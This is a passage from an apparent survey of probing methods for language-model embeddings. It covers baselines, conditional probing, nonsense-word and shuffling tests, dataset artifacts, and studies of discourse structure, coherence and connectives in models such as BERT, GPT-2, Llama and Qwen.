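Another option is to build test sentences in which single words carry no cue. Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, generated five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge" and asked what the vector for one word reveals about another. To test whether a vector showed if the subject was singular or plural, they used only past-tense verbs, since "questioned" has the same form either way. GloVe vectors stayed at chance on every word except the one in question, so any success on the other words had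 to come from context. BERT's vectors for the other words revealed the subject's gender only about 75% of the time, although its vector for the subject did so almost perfectly. GPT's vectors for words after the subject also revealed the subject's gender almost perfectly, but its vectors for words before the subject were at chance, as they must be in a decoder. Feng and colleagues found the same weakness before the target word in Llama.

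Surface cues are hard to control for in natural text because word choice is naturally related to discourse labels. It is also unclear how well results from constructed sentences apply to newspaper articles.

An untrained network can be a hard baseline to beat. Zhang and Bowman gave a recurrent network random weights and probed its vectors for part of speech and supertags. When they trained the probe on all the labelled sentences, the random network came within 3 points of the best trained model on part of speech and within 8 on supertags. They suspected that the probe was recovering the neighbouring words from the vector and memorising which combinations went with which label. Two further experiments supported this. When they used only 1% of the labelled sentences, the random network did worse than every trained one and even worse than the lookup by word. When they trained probes to identify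 a neighbouring word from the vector, the random network did better than all the trained models.

Hewitt and Liang also probed an untrained network built on ELMo's static vectors. A linear probe predicted part of speech from it with 96.3% accuracy, against 96.6% for ELMo's second contextual layer. The gap was wider for identifying the word that each word depends on grammatically, at 79.9% against 84.5%. For discourse relations, an untrained transformer would pass on the words of both sentences in scrambled form, so a probe with many training examples could learn which pairs of words signal a relation. If a probe does much better on the trained model with the same number of examples, the model's training has contributed something, though possibly only by making the same cues easier to use.

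### An example with invented numbers

In an invented example, a researcher has 1,000 noun phrases, half of them new and half already mentioned. A surface baseline that uses part of speech and word frequency labels 82% of them correctly. A probe on the embeddings labels 88% correctly, and adding the surface cues to its input doesn't change that figure.

The probe scored 38 points above chance, only 6 more than a baseline that used the surface cues alone. Adding the cues to the probe's input did not change its score, presumably because the embeddings already contained them.

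The six-point gain is a third of the 18 points the baseline leaves to gain. The baseline gets 820 phrases right and 180 wrong. If the probe is right on 95% of the 820, or 779 phrases, its other 101 correct answers must come from the 180. It is then right on 56% of the phrases where following the cues would score 0%. Random errors could not produce this, because a probe that followed the cues but flipped 5% of its answers at random would also be right on 95% of the 820, but on only nine of the 180.

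The 95% is an assumption, and a researcher should report the actual figure. The overall accuracies imply only that the probe is right on at least 60 of the 180, or a third.

Even 56% would not show that the embeddings encode discourse knowledge. The baseline probably labels a rare noun such as "asbestos" as new every time it occurs, so repeated nouns would account for many of its errors. Self-attention can easily compare a word with earlier words, and the embeddings may simply reflect whether the same word has occurred before, which is also a surface cue. If adding this cue raised the baseline to 87%, only one point of the gain would remain.

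Some researchers deliberately test probes on examples with misleading surface cues. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to predict what capabilities a user's request calls for, and tested them on 220 requests with misleading wording. The probes got all three parts of the label right for 60% of these requests, compared with 36 to 39% for baselines that used word counts, short word sequences or general-purpose sentence embeddings. A similar test set for discourse might include examples of contrast and negation that each occur without the other.

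### Conditional probing

Adding the cues to the probe's input, as in the example, is the basis of conditional probing. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed it because the usual practice, which is to probe the embedding and the baseline separately and subtract the scores, can give the wrong answer. In their method, B is a vector of baseline information. The researcher joins B end to end with the embedding R and trains one probe on the result. A second probe gets B joined to a vector of zeros, so that both have inputs of the same length. The score is

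Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0])

If performance is measured by the cost of the labels in bits, this estimates the conditional form of usable information:

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

With the surface cues as B, the right-hand side is the gain over the surface baseline. For the invented example, assume that each predictor is equally confident in all its answers, so the baseline always gives a probability of 0.82 to the label it chooses. Its average cost is then

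−0.82 log₂ 0.82 − 0.18 log₂ 0.18 ≈ 0.680 bits

The same calculation for 88% gives 0.529 bits, so the embeddings add about 0.15 bits of information. With no input, the loss would be one bit, so the cues remove 0.32 bits and the embeddings remove 22% of the rest. Real probes are more confident about some phrases than others, so their losses would differ from these even at the same accuracy.

Subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the probe's can make a useful embedding look worthless. For example, an embedding might contain a number that indicates the correct label for 100 of the 180 phrases the baseline gets wrong, 50 of them new and 50 already mentioned, and is zero for every other phrase. A probe on this embedding alone gets those 100 right and has to guess the other 900, so it scores about 55%, which is 27 points below the baseline's 82%. But a probe with both inputs can use the embedding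 for those 100 phrases and the surface cues for the rest, and it reaches 92%.

In Pimentel and colleagues' comparison of BERT with fastText, BERT appeared to contain less information about part of speech in Turkish. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this comparison subtracted the results of separate probes. A probe given both vectors could ignore BERT's, so the conditional gain from adding BERT cannot be negative, apart from estimation error.

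Hewitt and colleagues tried the method on ELMo and RoBERTa with linear probes, using each model's static input vectors as B. For ELMo, subtraction gave 0.20 bits about part of speech in the first contextual layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the gap between the layers. Much of the second layer's apparent weakness therefore came from information that the static vectors already supplied. This also helps answer whether ELMo's second layer represents part of speech worse or just makes words harder to identify, which selectivity left open. In RoBERTa, subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part available from the static vectors fades, while the part that depends on context persists into much deeper layers.

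The estimates are not exact. In theory, the conditional figure can never be lower than the one from subtraction, but for sentiment in ELMo's first contextual layer it was 0.17 bits, compared with 0.18 from subtraction. The joint probe has more weights to fit, which probably made it perform slightly worse on unseen data. The same problem could hide a very small gain in a discourse experiment. Hewitt and colleagues did not test any discourse label, but the method works for any property and any list of cues.

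### Nonsense words and shuffled sentences

If a probe depends on a cue, its accuracy should fall when the cue is removed. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tested this on two kinds of probe that recover a sentence's grammatical tree. They trained the probes on ordinary English, then tested them on sentences in which they had replaced many of the words with invented ones, like those in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". Each invented word had the ending and part of speech of the word it replaced, so the sentence kept its grammar but lost most of its meaning.

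The test covered the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, as well as GPT-2. One probe chooses which pairs of words to link and is scored by the percentage of correct links. Its score fell by an average of 15.4 points on the nonsense sentences, though BERT stayed 20.4 points ahead of fastText vectors combined with word positions. The other probe predicts how many links apart two words are and is scored by the correlation between predicted and true distances. On this measure, the baselines came much closer to the models. A baseline that uses only sentence length, always predicting the most typical tree for that length, trailed BERT by 0.078 on normal text and 0.037 on nonsense, a 53% smaller gap. RoBERTa's lead shrank by 77%. On nonsense, GPT-2 scored 0.580, below the 0.584 that comes from linking each word to the next.

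The probes evidently relied in part on what the words mean. How much grammar the models represent is less clear, because the invented words were unfamiliar to both the models and the probes. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell drew no conclusion about that. They wrote that a fair test would also train the probes on nonsense, but they did not have enough invented words to do this.

Replacing real words with invented ones works better for some discourse labels than others. In "A blick met a dax. The dax laughed.", a reader can tell that the second sentence is about something already mentioned. But if the verbs in "Max fell. John pushed him." were invented, nobody could tell that the second event caused the first, so a drop in accuracy wouldn't count against the probe. The examples would also need to vary in whether the noun is repeated, or the probe could succeed by detecting repetition.

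Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, removed a cue from the model's training instead. They trained RoBERTa from scratch on books and Wikipedia with the words of every sentence in random order. In another version they shuffled the text but kept some sequences of up to four words together. A third version was trained on words drawn at random according to their frequency, so it could learn how common words are but not which ones occur together. They then probed all of the models on normal sentences and tested them directly, by hiding a verb and comparing the probabilities of its singular and plural forms:

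| Training text | Probe: finding the word each word depends on (%) | Direct test: singular or plural verb (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.0 | 91.2 |
| Shuffled, some four-word sequences kept | 85.6 | 66.9 |
| Shuffled word by word | 79.4 | 59.0 |
| Random words by frequency | 80.1 | 65.4 |

The probe, which had a hidden layer and was trained on normal sentences, scored almost as well on the model trained on shuffled four-word sequences as on the normal one, but the two models differed by 24 points on the direct test. A model that had learned only word frequency was just 7 points behind on the probe. On simpler probing tasks, the normally trained model beat the shuffled ones in only one of five tasks about meaning. Its vectors predicted verb tense with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 87.9% for the model trained on fully shuffled sentences. Many probing tasks evidently require little knowledge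 that a model can get only from word order.

The shuffled models are an imperfect baseline. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) argues in reply that they still learn about word order. If so, a small gap between the shuffled models and the normal model may partly reflect order information that survived the shuffling.

Shuffling words within sentences also leaves much of discourse unchanged, because the sentences stay in order and a model can still learn which topics tend to follow one another. For a discourse probe, the more relevant comparison would be with a model trained on intact sentences in random order, or on sentences from unrelated documents. If the probe did as well on this model's embeddings as on normal ones, predicting the discourse labels would not require anything learned from connected text.

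### Repeated items in the test data

Some surface cues come from how researchers put a dataset together. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) examined 17 edge-probing datasets and counted the test items that also occur in the training data, always with the same label. A probe can label these items correctly by memorizing the words. They made up 97% of the test data for part of speech in the Penn Treebank and 37% for coreference in OntoNotes, a large annotated corpus.

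Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed repeated items from the test sets and compared BERT and RoBERTa with copies with random weights. In 11 of the 17 datasets, the random copies lost more accuracy than the trained models. With a linear probe on part of speech, the random copy of BERT lost 62% of its accuracy, while BERT itself lost 14%. After this, the trained models beat the random ones in almost every dataset. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent on three of the sets. For coreference in OntoNotes, they kept the repeated items but balanced the two labels, because most of the original test pairs are labelled "not coreferent".

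| Test set | Linear probe: trained BERT | Linear probe: random weights | Hidden layer: trained BERT | Hidden layer: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, Penn Treebank | 83.3 | 24.8 | 84.3 | 48.8 |
| Coreference, OntoNotes | 70.5 | 60.4 | 85.9 | 73.1 |
| Coreference, difficult pronouns | 48.4 | 49.7 | 59.9 | 49.7 |

The part-of-speech result shows that much of the earlier similarity between trained and random networks came from the test data. Ray Choudhury and Kalra concluded that simple probes are adequate once the data are clean, and questioned whether large datasets need measures such as description length. But the filtered set is 3% of the original and consists of unusual cases, so 83% does not estimate how well the probe does on ordinary text.

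The results are less clear for coreference, which is closer to discourse. A probe with a hidden layer scores 36 points above chance on BERT, but it also scores 23 points above chance on a random copy of BERT. On the difficult pronouns, BERT beats its random copy only when the probe has a hidden layer, and even then RoBERTa barely beats its own (51.6% against 50.3%). That set has fewer than 1,800 training examples, which may be too few for the probe to learn the task.

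Removing repeated items eliminates only one kind of cue. The pair "Michelle" and "he" may never have occurred in training, but a probe that detects gender in both words can still reject it. Similar wording in the training and test sets may also raise accuracy, even when no item is repeated. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested probes for grammatical correctness across 40 sets of sentences. Accuracy correlated with how many words the training and test sets shared and how similar their sentence lengths were. According to the paper, the probes' success did not depend on this similarity, but the correlations are a reason to report how similar the two sets are.

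### Predicting the embedding from the cues

It is also possible to reverse the direction of the prediction. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, introduced what they call an encoding probe, which receives a list of known features and tries to reconstruct the model's embedding from them. The probe is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Its error is the unexplained variance, the proportion of the variation in the embeddings that it fails to predict:

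UV = SS_res / SS_tot = 1 − R²

SS_res is the sum of the squared errors, and SS_tot is the sum of the squared differences from the average embedding. The researchers train the probe with all the features, remove one set, retrain it, and measure how much the unexplained variance rises. If grammatical features only matter because certain words tend to have them, removing them should not raise the unexplained variance as long as the word features remain.

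Shen and colleagues tested BERT on about 180,000 tokens from audiobook transcripts. They represented the words by fastText vectors, and the grammar by part of speech, dependency label, position, sentence length and depth in the grammatical tree. Removing either set of features increased the unexplained variance in BERT's embeddings, so the embeddings reflect grammar beyond what static word vectors predict. Removing the word vectors had the larger effect.

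The same design could test information status by adding it to the word and grammar cues and then removing it. Like conditional probing, this would test whether the label and the embedding are still related when the cues are held constant. The encoding probe also measures how much of the embedding's variation a property accounts for, which can be small even when an ordinary probe predicts the property well. In a speech model that Shen and colleagues had trained to recognise speakers, an ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds from the top layers, but the sounds explained almost none of the variation there. The same could be true of discourse properties.

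Comparisons between feature sets need some caution because a richer set can explain more just by containing more numbers. Linear regression also misses nonlinear relationships, and an omitted feature could be responsible for the apparent contribution of an included one.

### Equally accurate probes that rely on different cues

Two probes can have the same accuracy and still differ in how much they rely on a cue. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, explains this with a target T and a correlated attribute N, each either 0 or 1. One probe's score is T, and another's is T + 0.5N. Both probes give every positive example a score of at least 1 and every negative example a score of at most 0.5, so both rank all positives above all negatives. But only the second probe's score changes when N changes and T stays the same.

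Klein measured how much a correlated attribute affects linear probes, using several kinds of probe trained on different layers of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. One target was whether a short biography describes a surgeon or a nurse, and the correlated attribute was the person's gender. Klein made gender match its usual profession in 90% of the training data. A language model then edited test biographies to change only the gender, and two models checked the edits. Klein divided the average change in a probe's score by the average difference between surgeons and nurses, so a result of 1 would mean that changing the gender moved the score as much as changing the profession.

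On Qwen, 65 probes were statistically equivalent to the best one at ranking the two professions, but changing the gender moved their scores by 0.09 to 0.42. Among equivalent probes for a restaurant review's opinion of the service, sensitivity to its opinion of the food ranged from 0.54 to 0.83. For negative product reviews, sensitivity to negation words ranged only from 0.03 to 0.12. More accurate probes were more sensitive to the attribute in some tasks and less sensitive in others, so accuracy can't be used to decide which probe to trust.

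How sensitive a probe was to an attribute other than its target depended more on how the two were correlated in the training data than on how they are correlated in ordinary text. First-person writing is about equally common in positive and negative product reviews. Yet when Klein selected training reviews so that first-person writing was correlated with negative opinions, the probes became at least as sensitive to it as to negation. When the attribute and the target were independent in the training data, the systematic effect mostly disappeared. Where the data could not be balanced, choosing the probe that did best on examples where the attribute suggested the wrong answer helped. This reduced sensitivity to gender on Qwen from 0.22 to 0.13, with almost no loss of accuracy. When Klein also included probes with the direction associated with gender removed, the same selection rule reduced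 it to 0.03.

Neither Klein nor Shen and colleagues tested discourse labels, but Klein's results suggest training a probe for contrast on equal numbers of contrasts with and without negation, then testing it on sentences edited to add or remove a negation without changing the relation. This is harder for information status. Pronouns that introduce something new are so rare that a balanced training set would be small and full of unusual sentences, and changing a pronoun to a full noun phrase often makes the text seem to be about someone else.

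## Document structure and sentence order

Most of the baselines described so far come from studies of grammar. Probing studies of document structure have used them much less, so their results are harder to interpret.

In the invented text "The bridge closed on Monday. Inspectors had found a crack in a cable. It ran for two metres. Drivers must now take the ferry.", the closure is the central point, and the second sentence supports it by giving the reason. Readers also notice where one unit of content ends and the next begins. Sentence order matters too, because "it" would seem to refer to the ferry if the third sentence came last.

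Shuffling the four sentences changes their structure but not their topic, since they still describe the same closure in exactly the same words. But if a sentence about a bank's profits replaced the last one, a program could detect the change just by counting related words. A program can therefore do well on a task that tests whether sentences belong together by measuring topic similarity alone.

### Seven tasks for seven models

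Koto and colleagues probed four encoders (BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA), one decoder (GPT-2), and two models with six encoder layers followed by six decoder layers (BART and T5). Most have 110 to 121 million parameters, but ALBERT has only 12 million. The researchers froze each model and trained a small classifier on each of its 12 layers.

The table gives English results for three of the models, with the first layer's score followed by the best layer's. Most scores are accuracies. Sentence order is scored by rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and averages 0 for random ones, and unit boundaries are scored by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1. The "no text" column gives the score from guessing at random or always choosing the most common label, calculated from the paper's label counts.

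| Task | No text | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the real next sentence out of four | 0.25 | 0.36, 0.99 | 0.78, 0.96 | 0.86, 0.93 |
| Restore the order of 3 to 7 sentences | 0 | 0.28, 0.35 | 0.29, 0.39 | 0.26, 0.34 |
| Choose one of 15 connectives | 0.20 | 0.28, 0.59 | 0.46, 0.54 | 0.47, 0.52 |
| Tell which of two spans is the nucleus, or whether both are | 0.59 | 0.62, 0.81 | 0.72, 0.79 | 0.72, 0.77 |
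| Choose one of 18 RST relations | 0.37 | 0.38, 0.65 | 0.55, 0.61 | 0.55, 0.60 |
| Find the boundaries between units | – | 0.30, 0.56 | 0.68, 0.92 | 0.35, 0.42 |
| Pick the right ending for a story out of two | 0.50 | 0.58, 0.76 | 0.72, 0.85 | 0.73, 0.77 |

In their better layers, all seven models chose the next sentence with accuracy above 0.8, but the correlation between their predicted sentence order and the true order peaked at about 0.4. Koto and colleagues concluded that the models are ineffective at modelling discourse over several sentences.

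Topic probably explains much of the high scores for choosing the next sentence. In one example, the context is about a ship that capsized, leaving few survivors. The right answer is about a search for missing people, while the wrong ones are about a television channel, opposition candidates, and six men acquitted of an atrocity. GPT-2's first layer already reaches 0.86 on this task. Its probe received averages of the token vectors, and after a single layer these averages probably still reflect mostly which words occur.

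BERT starts at only 0.36, but much of the difference between its early layers and those of the other models may come from how Koto and colleagues represented the input. For BERT and ALBERT, they used the vector of a special token at the start of the input instead of averaging the vectors for this task. At the first layer, that vector contains little information about the rest of the input. BERT's low starting score may therefore not mean that its knowledge of discourse builds up gradually.

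Neither the paper nor its appendix includes a baseline that uses surface features, static embeddings or an untrained network. The nearest substitute is the first layer of a model with averaged vectors. For nuclearity, a probe on RoBERTa's first layer scores 13 points above always guessing the most common label, and the best layer adds only 7 more. For relations, the figures are 18 and 6. Since the first layer has already mixed in some context, the comparison may understate what context contributes. It still suggests that much of the probes' success depends on information already present in the first layer, and no result in the paper rules out surface cues as the explanation.

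The results in other languages also call for caution. Koto and colleagues tested a separate BERT model for each of Chinese, German and Spanish. In Chinese, the first four layers score 0.53 on nuclearity and 0.36 on connectives, exactly what always guessing the most common label would give. In German, always guessing the most common connective is right 43% of the time, and no layer gets above 45%. The German connective probe had only 900 training examples, so the result is weak evidence about the model either way.

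Correlations for sentence order peaked at 0.4 in English but reached 0.65 in German, 0.58 in Spanish and 0.45 in Chinese. The English texts were news articles and the others came from Wikipedia, so genre may explain the difference. Encyclopedia articles tend to open with a definition, which is easy to recognise as a first sentence. German BERT's first layer already scores 0.58.

### Where the information appears

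In BERT, accuracy on nuclearity rises from 0.65 in layer 4 to 0.75 in layer 5, peaks at 0.81 in layer 8, and falls to 0.76 in layer 12. The larger BERT has a similar jump, from 0.68 in layer 11 to 0.77 in layer 12 of 24. In ALBERT, much of the gain comes in the last layer, where accuracy on relations rises from 0.52 to 0.63. As with grammar, probing only the top layer would underestimate BERT, but a probe of ALBERT needs to include that layer.

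The pattern is different for discourse unit boundaries, which RoBERTa detects best in its second layer. BART's score falls from 0.89 in its third layer to 0.10 in its first decoder layer. Early layers may suffice because commas, full stops and words such as "which" often mark a boundary. A baseline using punctuation and part of speech would test this, but Koto and colleagues did not include one.

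Scores on the story-ending test generally improve in deeper layers, which the researchers took as a sign that those layers capture high-level understanding of stories. But they used the first version of the test, whose endings have known biases, because the test labels for the improved version were not public. The first layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 already reach 72 to 73%, so biased wording may account for much of the score.

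### How much a sentence reveals about its own position

*Evaluation Benchmarks and Learning Criteria for Discourse-Aware Sentence Representations* (Chen, Chu and Gimpel, 2019) introduced DiscoEval, a collection of seven groups of tasks. One task directly tests the objection that a sentence's wording gives away its position. The probe receives five consecutive sentences, one of which has been moved to the front, and has to predict where that sentence belongs. Chance accuracy is 20%.

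The researchers ran this task with a recurrent network they had trained to predict neighbouring sentences. The probe was right 47.3% of the time with all five sentences and 43.2% of the time with only the sentence in question, so 85% of its advantage over chance required no information about the other sentences. The bridge example makes this plausible, since "The bridge closed on Monday" could easily open a text but "It ran for two metres" could not. Koto and colleagues' ordering task may contain the same cue, which would explain why the first layers do nearly as well as the best ones.

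BERT's larger version scored 53.8% on the position task, while one person averaged 84.7% across Wikipedia, scientific abstracts and short stories. (The paper's summary row appears to swap the person's averages for this task and a simpler one, putting two sentences in order.) On the simpler task, BERT scored 70.4% on Wikipedia and the person scored 64%, though on just 50 examples. Some pairs of sentences evidently work in either order, so even a perfect model of discourse would not score 100%.

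In another DiscoEval task, the probe receives six sentences and has to detect whether one came from a different text. For Wikipedia, Chen and colleagues took the replacement from an article in similar categories, which makes topic a less useful clue. BERT scored 65.1% and the person scored 98%, where chance is 50%. BERT's score is far below the 99% for choosing the next sentence in Koto and colleagues' experiment. Besides topic, the experiments differ in how the encoder receives the sentences. DiscoEval encodes each sentence separately, so the vector for one sentence contains nothing about the others and the probe has to make every comparison. Koto and colleagues gave BERT the context and the candidate sentence together.

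The low scores also depend on how a model is trained. *Pretraining with Contrastive Sentence Objectives Improves Discourse Performance of Language Models* (2020) reported that a model trained with an additional sentence-level objective beat the previous best results on four DiscoEval tasks, again with its weights frozen.

### Rhetorical features and an automatic parser

*Examining the rhetorical capacities of neural language models* does include static baselines. Its probes predict 24 features of a document's RST tree: how often each of 18 relations occurs, the average and variance of two measures of depth, and the average and variance of unit length. The researchers arranged a document's token vectors as the rows of a matrix X and computed

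A = (XW)ᵀ(XW)

The learned matrix W reduces each token's vector to ten numbers, so A is a ten-by-ten table for a document of any length. The probe predicts each feature as a weighted sum of the entries in A. Because A adds up contributions from every token, it also reflects the document's length, and longer documents contain more relations. The static baselines used the same probe, so length alone should not explain an advantage over them.

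The researchers rescaled each feature to a variance of 1, so always predicting the average would give a squared error of about 1. Random vectors, one for each word, gave 0.724, GloVe gave 0.720 and fastText gave 0.699. Word identity alone accounts for about 28% of the variance, and fastText adds only another two or three points. The errors listed for random guessing are far higher, but they are not comparable, since the figure for unit length, 128.9, matches the variance of those features before rescaling.

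BERT, its multilingual version and RoBERTa beat all of these baselines in almost every layer. This is better evidence than a probe's score alone, but it does not separate discourse structure from other effects of context, such as distinguishing two senses of a word. GPT-2 did worse than the static vectors when the researchers averaged its layers. They suggested that rhetorical features require context from both sides, which a decoder lacks. But GPT-2's vectors also identify the words, so if random vectors do better, part of the problem must be that this small probe cannot easily extract the information in GPT-2's vectors.

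The labels are a bigger difficulty because an automatic parser produced the trees for the 40,833 documents, which were film reviews. Parsers of that time classified relations with only slightly above 60% accuracy, and people agreed with the annotators in about 66% of cases. The parser was trained on *Wall Street Journal* articles and made mistakes on informal writing, such as treating the interjection "well" as a summary. A probe that predicts the parser's output may have partly learned the words and constructions the parser relies on.

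The researchers repeated the experiment on the hand-annotated RST corpus, and the models ranked similarly. Errors were lower on this corpus, and the researchers named overfitting as one possible reason. Overfitting would explain the lower errors only if they measured them on the training texts, in which case the results do not show how well the probes would do on new documents.

### Trees from attention weights

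Researchers can also look for document structure without training a probe. Each of BERT's 12 layers has 12 attention heads, which compute weighted sums in parallel. Huber and Carenini (2022), in *Towards Understanding Large-Scale Discourse Structures in Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models*, built RST trees from the weights of individual heads.

For each pair of discourse units, the method averaged the attention weights between one unit's tokens and the other's, in both directions. A search algorithm then found the tree that best kept strongly linked units together. For documents longer than the model's input limit, the method moved a window along the text one token at a time and averaged the weights where windows overlapped.

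They built two kinds of tree. One groups units into nested spans, and the other links each unit directly to the unit it depends on. These are the percentages that agreed with human annotation on 38 *Wall Street Journal* articles:

| Source of the tree | Nested spans | Direct links |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, best head | 35.7 | 45.3 |
| BART's encoder, best head | 39.1 | 41.7 |
| BERT's design with random weights, best head | 25.5 | 13.3 |
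| Fixed pattern | 9.3 | 40.4 |
| Parser trained on annotated trees | 72.0 | 71.2 |

The fixed pattern for spans is a tree that always branches to the right, and the one for direct links is a chain that connects each unit to its neighbour. On spans, BERT beats the fixed pattern by 26 points, but even random weights beat it by 16. Random weights are therefore the more informative baseline, and BERT beats them by 10 points and BART by 14. For direct links, the chain is the harder baseline, and BERT beats it by 5 points and BART by 1. On GUM, a corpus with 12 genres, BART's lead falls to 0.1 points. Huber and Carenini found that the models' link trees resemble the chain, so much of their apparent success comes from linking neighbours.

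These scores also come from whichever head did best on the test documents. The median BERT head scored 27.0 on spans and 17.4 on direct links. Choosing the best of 144 heads raises the score somewhat by luck, although it raises the random network's score in the same way. If the information is real, only some heads contain much of it. Huber and Carenini found that the same heads did well after further training on other tasks, which is hard to explain by luck.

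Another useful baseline would be a tree that first groups the units within each sentence and then joins the sentences. Many RST spans are sentences, so a head that mostly links words in the same sentence could recover those spans without any information about which parts of a document are central.

### Telling a text from its shuffled version

In the shuffle test, a model must distinguish a document from a copy with its sentences in random order. Both contain the same words, so the topic doesn't help. In *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?*, Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned the larger RoBERTa model on this task, and it scored 97.8%. They doubted that this meant the model could judge coherence, because it may only have learned to recognise signs of shuffling, such as a document that starts with a pronoun.

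One study proposed detecting shuffled text with models that have had no training on it. With GPT-2, the method computes the probability of the original and shuffled versions of a text and labels the less probable one as shuffled. The medium-sized GPT-2, which is larger than the one Koto and colleagues probed, was right in 92.9% of cases on average across news, legislation and Reddit posts. Accuracy did not consistently rise with model size. On news, the smallest model scored 47.2%, the medium one 91.2% and the large one 73.2%.

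GPT-2 medium's success at detecting shuffled documents suggests that a poor result from an ordering probe does not mean a model is insensitive to order. However, a model can detect shuffling from a few odd transitions, while restoring the order requires placing every sentence.

Laban and colleagues then made the test harder by shuffling blocks of several sentences, which keeps the transitions within each block intact. Documents had at most 20 sentences, so shuffling blocks of five can break the text in at most three places, compared with 19 for single sentences. The medium GPT-2's average accuracy fell from 94.5% with single sentences to 77.9% with blocks of five, and on Reddit it fell to 53.8%, close to guessing. People's accuracy stayed between 93 and 97.5% on the news articles. GPT-2 therefore seems to have relied heavily on local transitions, which may involve little more than a pronoun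 near its noun or a continued subtopic.

Having such models fill in missing words gives some idea of which local links they can use. *Evaluating Discourse Cohesion in Pre-trained Language Models* (He, Long and Xiong, 2022) does this with 1,554 examples from short stories, in which the missing word ties two sentences together. For neighbouring sentences, the larger RoBERTa correctly filled in 81.5% of repeated nouns (86% for people) and 85.5% of references such as pronouns (95.2% for people). It filled in only 48.5% of connectives correctly, compared with 92.5% for people.

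He and colleagues also removed the preceding sentence. The average probability RoBERTa gave a repeated noun then fell from 0.66 to 0.14, while for a synonym it fell only from 0.27 to 0.11. The preceding sentence clearly affects the model's predictions, most strongly when the answer is a word that already occurs in it. These tests measure the model's output and do not show what a probe could find in its embeddings.

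### Coherence in models of 2025 and 2026

The models in all of these studies are now outdated, and few researchers have repeated the experiments on larger ones. Recent studies mostly test whether embeddings distinguish coherent from incoherent texts.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, compared sets of texts using embeddings from Qwen3.5-27B. They put each passage in a prompt that asks for one word to describe it, taking into account its coherence and the order of its ideas, and took the last token's vector from the third-to-last layer. They then measured the distance between the vectors of 500 altered passages and those of human texts, in units of the variation between two sets of human texts.

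With Qwen's embeddings, shuffling the sentences gave a distance of 358, while paraphrasing that kept the meaning gave 6. A measure based only on word counts did not change, as expected. Measures based on BERT and on MiniLM, a small sentence encoder, barely changed with shuffling (1.0 and −0.3). Qwen's embeddings thus contain a good deal of information about sentence order that word counts do not. It is unclear whether that information reflects document structure or the stray pronouns and connectives that shuffling also produces.

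Contradictions gave a distance of 84 and reversed causes gave only 26, although both were well above the distance for paraphrasing. Liu and colleagues found that smaller Qwen models responded weakly to these errors. Their measure compares sets of texts, so even a very large distance does not show how accurately a probe could classify one passage. The prompt made the largest Qwen model's embeddings more sensitive to incoherence than to paraphrasing, but it often had the opposite effect on GPT-2.

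De Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, trained linear probes on individual stories. They used 25 pairs of stories in which a critical sentence, such as one where Mary orders a cheeseburger, fits the preceding text in one version and contradicts it in the other. The sentence is identical in both versions, so a static embedding of its words would not help distinguish them. Both versions of a story were kept together in either the training or the test data. Across six Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the probes were 80 to 96% accurate at the end of the critical sentence.

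Accuracy fell to between 60 and 82% by the end of the story. The models may have lost the information, or it may have stayed at the earlier token, where later tokens could still reach it through attention. When asked to rate coherence on a seven-point scale, four of the six models gave the two versions average ratings less than a point apart.

With only 50 stories, each one accounts for two percentage points of accuracy, so small differences between models mean little. De Langis and colleagues also note that the probes may detect surprise instead of incoherence. The models assigned the critical sentence a lower probability in the incoherent version, and this difference alone separated the versions with 69 to 88% accuracy. The probes did better when an event clashed with its setting than when a character acted against an established trait, but people's reading times did not differ significantly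 between the two. Word associations could contribute to this, since "vegetarian" and "cheeseburger" rarely appear together. A story in which Mary surprises her friends but has a good reason would help distinguish surprise from incoherence.

*When Context Misleads* (2026) used a much smaller model, a Dutch GPT-2. Linear probes on its final layer distinguished four kinds of coherent and incoherent text fairly well, and the probes' errors resembled coherence illusions, in which people accept an incoherent text as coherent. None of these recent studies tested whether embeddings encode which parts of a document are central. The closest is *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set* (2025), which trained classifiers to predict the type of relation between two spans from the attention scores of recent decoders.

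## Discourse relations with and without a connective

"Max fell because John pushed him" and "Max fell before John pushed him" differ only in the connective, which determines the discourse relation. The push explains the fall in the first sentence and comes after it in the second. A probe could label both relations correctly from the connective alone.

*Let's be explicit about that* (2021) cites Pitler and Nenkova's finding that the connective alone is enough to classify explicit relations in English with more than 94% accuracy. A probe's success on explicit relations is therefore weak evidence of discourse knowledge. Some connectives are still ambiguous. In *Using Syntax to Disambiguate Explicit Discourse Connectives in Text*, Pitler and Nenkova (2009) point out that "once" can link two events in time or mean "formerly".

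One remedy is to test only implicit relations. Another is to keep the connective and change the relation, as in this pair:

- Anna has slept badly since she moved house.
- Anna can sleep late since she works from home.

The first "since" is about time and the second gives a reason, so a probe that relied on the word alone would get one of them wrong. The verb forms still help to distinguish them, because "has slept" suits a period of time and "can sleep" does not. A good test would need many such pairs, with the verb forms varied independently of the relation.

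### Cues that remain without a connective

Implicit relations lack a connective, the strongest cue, but they still have others. The best known is the word pair, which takes one word from each span, such as "fell" and "pushed". According to *WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025), early systems for implicit relations used every such pair.

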